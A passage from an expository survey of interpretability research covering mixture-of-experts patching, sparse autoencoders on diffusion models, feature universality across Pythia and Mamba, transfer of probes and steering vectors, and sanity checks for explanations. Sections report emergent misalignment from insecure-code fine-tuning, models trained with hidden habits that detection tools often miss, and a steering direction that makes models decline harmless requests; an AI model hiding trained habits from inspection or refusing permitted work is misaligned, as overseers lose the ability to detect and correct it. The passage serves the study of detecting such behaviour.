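They applied the method to Qwen3-30B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, and Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8. The table shows how much each patch raised the logit difference on facts they hadn't used to select the layer or expert.

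| | Qwen3-30B | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer restored | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Selected expert restored | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Selected expert's advantage over other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, a single expert accounted for 51.4% of the layer's effect. Its contribution was specific to the fact, because patches from other facts slightly lowered the difference. In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active one, but the two together raised the difference by 0.303 more than random pairs did, so the useful unit was the pair.

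Lu and colleagues think that having many small experts may make a model easier to take apart, but the two models also differ in their training data, tokenizers and much else. The effect in Qwen3 was also only partial, since the patch never made the correct answer the model's top choice.

Experts and routers also offer new places to intervene. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) removed individual experts by setting their weights to zero. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) steers the router by raising or lowering its scores for chosen experts. Its stronger version guarantees an expert's selection by giving it the highest score, but does this for only one or two experts per token, and the router selects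 the rest as usual. Ordinary steering vectors can't control the choice of experts this directly.

### Diffusion language models

At each step, a diffusion language model predicts a token for every blank in the text, keeps some of the predictions and leaves the rest blank for the next step. Its predictions may change between steps, so the effect of a patch depends on which position and step the analyst chooses.

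*Induction in Both Directions* (2026), a study of how such models pick up patterns from their input, still described research on their mechanisms as emerging in July 2026. Some of this research uses sparse autoencoders, which aren't tied to next-token prediction. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a list of features f and then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

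rebuilt x = W_d f + b_d

Training rewards reconstructing the activation accurately with few active features. Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature adds to the activation, so it can be used as a steering vector.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*DLM-Scope*, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They had to make two choices that don't arise for ordinary language models. The first was whether to train on activations at blank positions or filled ones, and they tried both. The second was when to steer, and they added a feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps, at all positions in Dream but only at the remaining blanks in LLaDA.

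They scored the finished text rather than a single token. The score is the increase in the intended concept plus 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity, so it penalises steering that makes the text less fluent. The table compares Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right.

| Layer | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream, features from blanks | Dream, features from filled positions |
|---|---|---|---|
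| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Steering worked better on Dream than on Qwen at every layer except 14, and the gap was largest at layer 27. Wang and colleagues tried the same range of strengths per application on both models, but they steered Dream at each of 30 steps and Qwen in one left-to-right pass. Repeated steering is an advantage for controlling a diffusion model, but because of it the scores don't show whether Dream's features are better.

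*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) also treats the denoising step as a variable, recording activations by step and layer. It steers sentiment, topic and style with a set of 20 features for each attribute.

Researchers usually test a sparse autoencoder by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measuring how much the model's prediction error rises, on the assumption that lost information makes predictions worse. But in the early layers of the diffusion model Dream, the error sometimes fell when only a few features were active, and the same pattern appeared in LLaDA, another diffusion model. The autoencoder may have removed noise. Whatever the reason, if the replacement can also improve predictions, a small change in error can't guarantee that the features preserve the original computation.

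Autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version, except at layer 27, where steering had worked best. At the other layers, reusing them avoids training a new set after every round of tuning.

Wang and colleagues also used the features to study the order in which Dream fills blanks, which is fixed in left-to-right models. On 800 school mathematics problems, Dream solved 8% when it filled blanks in random order, and 56% or 59%, depending on the measure of certainty, when it started with the tokens it was most certain of. In both certainty-based orders, the features at blank positions changed a lot early on and then settled, while features in deep layers kept changing even after the model had filled the position. With random order, the features changed less overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help in designing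 better orders, but they compared only three orders, so the link between feature changes and accuracy could easily be a coincidence.

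## Whether different models share features, circuits and usable tools

Researchers fitted the probes and steering vectors in the previous section separately to each model. If different networks had similar internals, a discovery about one would probably hold for others, and researchers could skip much of this work. The *universality hypothesis* is that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) traces the hypothesis to a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues and tests it on two architectures.

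Universality can hold to different degrees. Two models might detect the same things in a text but combine them differently. They might also run the same algorithm using different parts, in which case a description of one would fit both, but a tool built for one would fail on the other.

### Features in Pythia and Mamba

Individual units are a poor basis for comparing networks, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Mamba also has no close counterpart to the units in a transformer's MLPs. Sparse autoencoders avoid both problems, since they need only activation vectors. As in the diffusion models, an autoencoder rebuilds each activation x from features, which have their own directions and, for this activation, strengths f₁ to fₙ. Training minimises

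|x − rebuilt x|² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild the activation with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the single feature. This example has three directions for an activation of two numbers, but real autoencoders often have dozens of times more features than the activation has numbers.

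Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, which has 24. The two models use the same tokenizer and learned from the same text. The team trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of each model. They then ran a million tokens through both models and calculated how closely each Pythia feature's activations correlated with those of every Mamba feature. A Pythia feature's score is the highest of these correlations:

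score of feature i = maxⱼ correlation(vᵢ, vⱼ)

where v lists a feature's activation on every token. A score of 1 means that some Mamba feature rises and falls exactly in step with the Pythia feature. Because the score is the best of about 590,000 attempts, even random features score above zero, but their average was below 0.2.

For comparison, the team also matched Pythia's features with those of a second Pythia from a separate training run, and with those of new autoencoders trained on the original Pythia. The table gives average scores for three kinds of text and for larger models.

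| Pythia's features compared with | Mixed text (SlimPajama) | Web pages (OpenWebText) | Code from GitHub | Models with 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.74 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| Another training run of Pythia | 0.725 | 0.76 | 0.782 | 0.847 |
| New autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.806 | 0.81 | 0.806 | 0.878 |

On the mixed text, retraining only the autoencoders lowers the average score from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Retraining Pythia as well lowers it by another 0.081, and switching to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.044. So most of the mismatch seems to come from the autoencoders rather than the architecture. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the score against Mamba was within 0.05 of the score against the second Pythia.

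Raw units matched much less well, with an average score between Pythia and Mamba of 0.29, compared with 0.08 for random units. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), described raw units as having almost no similarity, which was too strong.

Matching features also tend to occur at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in Pythia's fourth layer usually has its best match near Mamba's eighth layer.

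The best-matched features are mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Features that respond to a theme across varied contexts tend to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such features may have the same meaning but respond most strongly to different examples, which lowers the correlation. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no recognisable pattern. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate how complex each feature was, and its ratings accounted for only 29% of the variation in human experts' ratings of 64 features. But noisy ratings are more likely to hide a trend than to create one, so simpler features probably do match better.

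A high score is therefore good evidence that two models share a feature, but a low score is weak evidence that they don't. Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

The high averages are also partly due to favourable conditions. Both models split text into the same tokens, and the residual stream contains the identity of the current token even before training. Autoencoders might therefore find matching single-token features in two untrained networks. Wang and colleagues used random features as a baseline, not untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from learning.

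Results for RWKV, the other recurrent model from the previous section, were weaker. Pythia's features scored an average of 0.61 against RWKV's, and RWKV's features scored 0.49 against Pythia's. The architecture may explain the lower scores, but checking this would require a second RWKV from a separate training run.

### The same algorithm in different parts

*Induction* means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. If a text contains "Harry Potter went home" and later "Harry", a language model will probably predict "Potter". A transformer does this mainly with two attention heads. The first marks the position of "Potter" as following "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, the second head finds the marked position and copies "Potter" into the prediction.

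Mamba can do induction too, although it has no attention heads. To find out how, Wang and colleagues used *path patching*, which replaces the activations along one route through a network while holding the other routes fixed. They replaced the recurrent state of one layer at a time with its value from a prompt in which a different token had followed "Harry". This lowered the logit of the correct token by 8 to 10 at layer 17 and by about 2 at most at layer 20, and it had little effect at most other layers.

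The pair enters layer 17's state one token late, at "went" rather than "Potter". Replacing the input to the state at "went" lowered the logit by 9 to 17, but replacing it at "Potter" had no effect. At "went", the short convolution before the state picks up both "Harry" and "Potter".

Both models therefore store each token together with its predecessor, and retrieve that token when the predecessor appears again. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two models implement the same algorithm, though they acknowledge comparing the circuits only by eye. They don't know why Mamba waits for an extra token before storing the pair, which it could in principle do as soon as it reads "Potter". A researcher who knew the transformer's circuit would have known which mechanism to look for in Mamba, but could easily have missed it by checking only the position of "Potter".

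In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found the same offset in a larger Mamba, the 48-layer Mamba-370M, doing a different task that researchers had first studied in GPT-2. The model completed prompts like "Then Ann, Ben and Cara went to the shop. Ann and Cara gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Ben", and got about 96% of them right.

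Patching suggested that layers 0 and 39 were important. To see which layers move information between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso blocked this movement in every layer, then restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. They repeated this for different sentence templates and different changes to the names. Layer 39 was always restored first, but layer 0 was unnecessary in 82% of cases. Layer 0 evidently matters mainly for processing each token on its own.

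The convolution in layer 39 moves each name one position forward, just as layer 17 does with pairs in the smaller model. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the input to layer 39's state for each name. They then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another name. This changed the model's answer to the new name more than 95% of the time.

The swaps worked among the three names in the first sentence, but much less well between those and the repeated names in the second. So some earlier layer must distinguish a name's first mention from its second. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso explained the circuit's bottleneck, but did not work out how the earlier layer makes this distinction or how the layers after 39 turn the result into an answer.

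They also ran an automatic search. Patching every connection separately is slow, so *edge attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (a − a′) · g

Here a is what one component sends to another in the normal run, a′ is what it sends when the prompt has different names, and g is the slope of the performance measure with respect to the receiving component's input. If a is 2, a′ is 0.5 and g is 3, the estimated effect is (2 − 0.5) × 3 = 4.5. The method relies on the residual stream rather than attention, so it also works on Mamba. The search confirmed that layer 39 is important, but it also found much activity elsewhere that nobody has explained.

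Most evidence for methods that search for circuits still comes from transformers. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library with 13 such methods. The team tested six on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen model lines, and the other seven only on GPT-2 with the object-identification task. Methods that read or replace activations run on any model the underlying software can load. For tools that rewrite weights, someone must also list by hand where each kind of model keeps its matrices.

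### Similar representations and different answers

A coarser way to compare two models is to check whether inputs that look alike to one also look alike to the other. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did this for 14 transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Their measure was *centred kernel alignment* (CKA):

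CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold the two models' activations, with a row for each problem and a column for each activation. Each column has its average subtracted, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If each model has a single activation, with values of −1, 0 and 1 on three problems in the first model and −2, 0 and 2 in the second, CKA is 4²/(2 × 8) = 1. If the second model's values are −1, 2 and −1 instead, CKA is 0. Rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by the same nonzero number doesn't change CKA.

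Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently, so discoveries about late-layer circuits are unlikely to transfer. Similarly, features in Pythia's later layers matched Mamba's features less well than those in Pythia's early layers did.

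Networks can be highly similar without any training. In a separate comparison, untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The transformer architecture seems to make networks similar from the start, and training then makes them less so. The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, perhaps because there are fewer ways to solve an arithmetic problem.

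Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct did the same for another model with 66% accuracy, only slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the part of the activations that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, and 5.5% changed in a larger test with 224 problems.

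They infer that the models contain information about correctness but that it has little influence on their answers. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. A probe that barely beats guessing may have picked out the wrong part of the activations. Removing a component can also have little effect because later layers compensate, as Zeng's team found in Qwen3.5.

### Carrying a tool to another model

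The most practical test of similarity is whether a tool built in one model works in another. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), the tools are directions in activation space, and a linear map converts them from a source model to a target model:

estimated target activation = source activation · W + b

To fit the map, the team ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and used ridge regression, which discourages large weights, to find the W and b that best predicted the target's activations from the source's. They then built a tool with labelled examples in the source model, converted it with the map and applied it to the target without using any of the target's labels. The 11 models came from five model lines and ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters, giving 110 pairs of source and target.

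One tool picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. It is the average difference between a model's activations after correct answers and after incorrect ones, based on 50 labelled questions. Another, a sentiment probe, is the average difference between activations on positive and negative film reviews. For the correctness tool, Armstrong and colleagues measured

recovery = (accuracy with the carried tool − accuracy with no tool) / (accuracy with the target's own tool − accuracy with no tool)

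Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered 52% of the science questions in the ARC benchmark correctly with no tool and 78% with its own tool. A carried tool that reached 65% would provide 13 points of that 26-point gain, a recovery of 50%.

The tools' performance depended heavily on the prompts the team used to fit the map. The table gives averages over all pairs in which the target's own tool was useful. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions.

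| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery on ARC | Recovery on TruthfulQA | Accuracy of sentiment probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and relevant prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map, random direction | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

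A negative recovery means the target did worse with the tool than without it. The relevant prompts were either film reviews or questions followed by candidate answers, all without labels. With these prompts, the transferred sentiment probe was as accurate as the target's own probe, which averaged 89.5%.

The figure was only 16% even though the 5,400 ordinary questions used for the map included 600 from ARC. Those 600 covered the right subject matter but had no candidate answers. The correctness tool reads activations after a candidate answer, so the map was built from the wrong kind of activation.

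### How much of a tool the map covers

A linear map can convert a direction accurately only if the activations used to fit it varied in that direction. The *coverage score* of Armstrong and colleagues measures how far they did. For a tool δ in the source model, it is

c = |δS| / |δ|, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

X holds the source activations used to fit the map, with their averages subtracted, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. S shrinks the tool most along directions where the data vary little. If the squared variation along an independent direction adds up to s, S multiplies that part of the tool by s/(s + λ).

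Suppose the tool is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and λ is 1. If s is 99 along the first direction and 1 along the second, S multiplies the first part by 0.99 and the second by 0.5. The result is (2.97, 2), which has a length of 3.58, so c is 3.58/5, or 0.72. If extra prompts raise s along the second direction to 19, the result is (2.97, 3.8) and c rises to 0.96.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models' activations correspond linearly, apart from random noise, the angle θ between the carried tool and the target's own tool satisfies, on average over the noise,

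sin θ ≤ κ · √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the tool. With c = 0.95 and κ = 1, the angle is at most 18 degrees. With κ = 3, it could be as much as 70 degrees, so high coverage guarantees a good tool only if the pair is also favourable.

Relevant prompts raised average coverage on ARC from 0.58 to 0.83. Across all pairs and maps, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.71 on ARC and 0.68 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.45 for the sentiment probe. Coverage requires no labels from the target, so a user can check it before relying on a transferred tool. It doesn't show which source model to choose, because that depends on κ.

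Limited coverage of subjects also explains why earlier attempts to map activations between models failed on new subjects. A map fitted to one of nine subjects had an R² of 0.48 on that subject but −1.94 on the other eight, which is worse than a constant guess. One map fitted to all nine did almost as well as the single-subject maps did on their own subjects, with an R² of 0.47. When the team left one subject out, the R² on that subject fell to −0.62, so even a broad map is unreliable on subjects it was not fitted to.

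Carrying a tool over to another model saves a modest amount of labelling. On ARC, the carried tool did about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target model, and worse than one built from 200. The benefit was clearer for sentiment. With ten unlabelled reviews used to extend the map, the carried probe was 9 points more accurate than a probe built from ten labelled reviews in the target model.

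These results are somewhat at odds with the sharp boundary that Usama and Chang draw, because the correctness and sentiment tools read activations three quarters of the way through each model. But reading information from a model is a weaker test than explaining its answers. Armstrong and colleagues never used these two tools to change a model's behavior, so the tools could work well even if the target model doesn't use the directions they read.

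The title *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* also claims more than the experiments show. All 11 models are transformers, so transferring tools between them doesn't test whether the tools work across architectures. The map needs only activation vectors, so the same experiment could be run on a transformer and Mamba. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether the conversion would preserve autoencoder features and circuits.

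### When random directions work as well

When a tool taken from one model changes another model's behaviour, the result needs a further check, because many disturbances can change behaviour. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small transformers, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated prompts, which is called emergent misalignment. Syed measured a narrow symptom of it by counting how many responses to 115 non-programming prompts contained code.

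The direction to subtract was the model's average activations after fine-tuning minus its average activations before. Within a single model, subtracting it worked well, reducing the number of responses with code from 70 to 32 in Qwen and from 83 to 32 in Llama, whereas random directions of the same length changed the count by at most 2. The result was similar for Ministral but borderline for Gemma, where one random direction also had a considerable effect.

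Syed then used linear maps to carry the directions between models. In six of the 12 pairings, the mapped direction reduced the count by 13 to 46. Gemma's direction worked slightly better in Qwen than Qwen's own, cutting the count from 70 to 27. But in all six pairings, random directions or directions at right angles to the mapped one had comparable effects, so the reductions are not strong evidence of a shared mechanism.

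Random directions had almost no effect in the first test and a large effect in the second. They always had the same length as the direction being tested, so the mapped directions were probably longer, and a large enough change in almost any direction may stop a model from writing code. Syed similarly suggests that the target models are sensitive to disturbance in general.

Armstrong and colleagues had more success transferring a steering direction that makes models decline harmless requests. Random directions reproduced at most 1% of its effect. But Armstrong and colleagues fitted their maps to thousands of prompts, while Syed used 115. They also steered in the middle of the model, while Syed steered at the last layer. Any of these differences could explain the different results, so it's unclear from these two studies which behaviours can be steered with a direction taken from another model.

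Transfer is easier between versions of one model because their activations already correspond, so no map is needed. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that a direction from one misaligned version strongly reduced misbehaviour in others. It also describes other vectors that cause misalignment but are almost at right angles to that direction (cosine similarity 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). Several directions can therefore control the same behaviour, so transferring one successfully doesn't show that the models share the others.

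### The effect of training method

Two models with the same architecture and behaviour can still differ greatly in how easy they are to interpret. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small transformers to have one of three hidden habits: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. Researchers call such models *model organisms* and use them to test whether interpretability tools can find a habit known to be there.

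The models started from either OLMo2-1B or Gemma-3-1B. Some learned their habit from example conversations, some from documents that conveyed it indirectly, and some from pairs of better and worse answers. The team used each of these methods with and without unrelated data mixed in, which made six variants. For a seventh, they worked the habit into the data for one stage of OLMo's original training. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might have seemed to work better on one model because that model's habit was stronger.

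They then tried four tools: steering, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and an activation oracle. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

The tools' success varied widely with the method used to train in the habit, and the training methods rarely kept the same ranking when the habit or the base model changed. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier work had found to make habits harder to detect, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Including the habit in the original training had a more consistent effect and usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret.

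Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 models on text written by "teacher" models that already had a habit. Each new model had a different base model from its teacher. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in new models with trained teachers, compared with 41.1% in the original models, although the habits were about equally strong. This may be because the original training data were stylistically odd and left traces that the tools could detect, whereas the teachers expressed their habits in more ordinary text.

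Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, but the team tested this only on the cake habit, which the tools rarely found anyway. All the models were small and the habits were harmless, so the figures may not apply to larger models or more serious behaviour.

These results complicate any comparison between architectures that uses one model of each, because if a tool works on a transformer and fails on a Mamba model, the cause could be a difference in training. The second Pythia in the feature comparison controls for random variation between training runs, but not for the training method. Paulo's team controlled for the training text by comparing Mamba with BTLM. To separate the effects of architecture and training method, researchers would need several models of each architecture, trained in several ways, and none of these studies has that for Mamba.

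## Telling a true explanation from one that merely fits

An explanation method can run on a new architecture and produce convincing results that have nothing to do with what the model learned. Neuroscientists demonstrated a similar problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. The scans seemed to show brain activity responding to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that attribution maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

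### Randomising the weights

If an explanation depends on what a network learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from normally trained networks.

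Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that involves no training. An outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird" no matter which network produced it.

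With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, because both methods multiply by the image. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, so these methods seem to pass the test only if researchers keep the signs.

The check needs only a network whose weights can be replaced, so it has spread easily. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applies it to text classifiers, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) to object detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) to a vision transformer.

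A method can pass this test without being faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method that returned new random noise every time would get an excellent score. A faithful method can also score badly, because randomising one block of a ResNet leaves what the other blocks added to the residual stream largely intact. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after such a change were still correlated, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too. The same caution probably applies to transformers and Mamba.

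Random networks also make a better baseline for probes than guessing does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends training the same probe on B randomised copies of the network, counting the k copies on which it scores at least as well as on the trained network, and calculating

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

If 7 of 100 random copies of a network do as well as the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is too high to rule out chance at the usual 0.05 threshold. On film reviews, sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test did not distinguish the trained network from random ones at any layer. Random layers still pass on information about which words are in the review, and a probe can learn from that alone that "excellent" suggests a positive review. For parts of speech, probes beat those on the random networks only at the middle layers.

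### Other checks

Insertion tests reverse deletion tests such as pixel-flipping. They start from a blank input, add the supposedly important parts first, and measure how fast the output rises. The two kinds of test can give different results. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. Deleting either one alone leaves the output at 1, which suggests that neither matters, but adding either one to a blank input raises the output to 1.

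Deletion tests can also disagree with weight randomisation tests. When Binder and colleagues replaced patches of images with blurred copies, Guided Backpropagation did far better than plain gradients, although it fails the randomisation test. They warn against choosing or rejecting a method by randomisation alone.

The most direct check is to test the explanation method on a network whose mechanism is already known. The six-weight network, for instance, needs both middle units to compute the distance between two numbers. If a circuit search tests it only on cases where the first number is larger, the second unit is always zero, and the search could return the first unit alone. That explanation would reproduce every output in the sample but would be wrong, because it leaves out a unit the network needs. The model organisms of the previous section allow only a weaker check, because their makers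 know which behavior they trained in but not how the network carries it out.

| Check | What it requires | What changes with the architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising weights | Access to the weights | How much of the original computation survives |
| Shuffling labels | Retraining the model | What counts as a label (for a language model, the next token) |
| Deleting or inserting inputs | Running the model on altered inputs | What replaces a missing pixel, word or link in a graph |
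| Changing internal parts | Access to the activations | Which parts to change, such as attention heads or a recurrent state |
| Comparing with a known mechanism | A network built to a known design | Someone has to build a new network |

### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Two descriptions of it, "either but not both" and "one without the other, or the reverse", always give the same answer but involve different intermediate steps.

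On binary inputs, the six-weight network follows the second description. Its unit h₁ detects the first input without the second, and h₂ detects the reverse. The following network follows the first description:

k₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

k₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = k₁ − 2k₂

Here k₁ is above zero if either input is 1, and k₂ is above zero only if both are.

| Inputs | h₁, h₂ | k₁, k₂ | Output of both networks |
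|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

Someone who used the second network as a stand-in for the first would predict every output correctly but misunderstand the mechanism. Many explanation methods besides distillation rely on stand-ins. Some circuit searches replace each MLP with a *transcoder*, a sparser network trained to imitate it, and trace the computation through the replacement. Their findings apply to the original only if both work the same way. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of such stand-ins among the field's open problems.

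New inputs can expose a bad stand-in. For inputs of 5 and 3, the six-weight network outputs 2 and the other network outputs −6. Interventions can also expose one. With both inputs at 1, switching off the second unit leaves the six-weight network's output at 0 but raises the other's to 2. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a stand-in and asks researchers to state which questions it should answer. A stand-in that only has to predict outputs could have almost any mechanism, but having to predict the effects of interventions as well is a much stricter requirement.

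### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is a formal criterion for claiming that a network carries out a particular algorithm. It requires a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, under which changing the activations has the same effect as making the matching change to the variables. To test a mapping, researchers replace the activations for one variable with those from a run on another input, then check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of swaps for which the outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

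In the second XOR network, k₂ should represent "both". With inputs of 1 and 0, k₁ is 1 and k₂ is 0. Copying k₂ from a run with two 1s changes it to 1, and the output becomes 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0 if the cut-off is ½. The algorithm also gives 0 when "either" and "both" are true. The six-weight network's middle layer can't pass this test for "both" because its activations are the same for two 0s as for two 1s, so the criterion correctly distinguishes the two mechanisms here.

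### Thousands of explanations for one network

In slightly larger networks, many explanations meet the usual criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (ICLR 2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, there were 536 ways to read a circuit's units as logic gates that fitted the activations, or about 45,500 across all the circuits.

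They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each fit. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had just one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

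These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network, as many of the thousands of explanations for XOR do. Their circuit test also deletes everything outside a circuit, regardless of what the deleted parts were doing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which two incomplete explanations both fit. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Deleting either unit leaves the output correct, so each alone is a perfect circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, since they are the same size. But if the input is 0 and A is set to 1, the output becomes 1, which an explanation containing only B fails to predict. After interventions on both units, the only explanation left is that the network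 has two routes, one through each unit, and either is enough.

Causal tests therefore rule out some explanations, but they may leave more than one. All 159 mappings in the XOR network passed a causal test. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the remaining explanations.

### When the mapping does the work

Causal tests also depend on which kinds of mapping researchers allow, and most use linear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible mapping is allowed, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The main conditions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output. A powerful enough mapping can then compute the algorithm's answer and choose activations that make the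 network produce it. The theorem does not apply to the six-weight network because its middle layer does not distinguish two 0s from two 1s.

Sutter and colleagues also fitted such mappings in practice, testing an algorithm for completing sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With a flexible mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear mappings, the accuracy followed the model's performance much more closely as it trained.

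However, the flexible mapping failed on test sentences containing names it had not been fitted to, so testing on new material is a good safeguard. Another is to allow only linear mappings, but this assumes that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against this assumption for some concepts, including a study of recurrent networks, so a restriction that suits one architecture could hide a real mechanism in another.

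### Misleading attention patterns

Attention patterns can look like a known algorithm without showing how a transformer works. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers that complete strings of nested brackets. After "[(", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". The textbook method keeps a list of open brackets, called a stack, and removes the latest one when it is closed. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that focused on the last unclosed bracket, as if the transformer used a stack.

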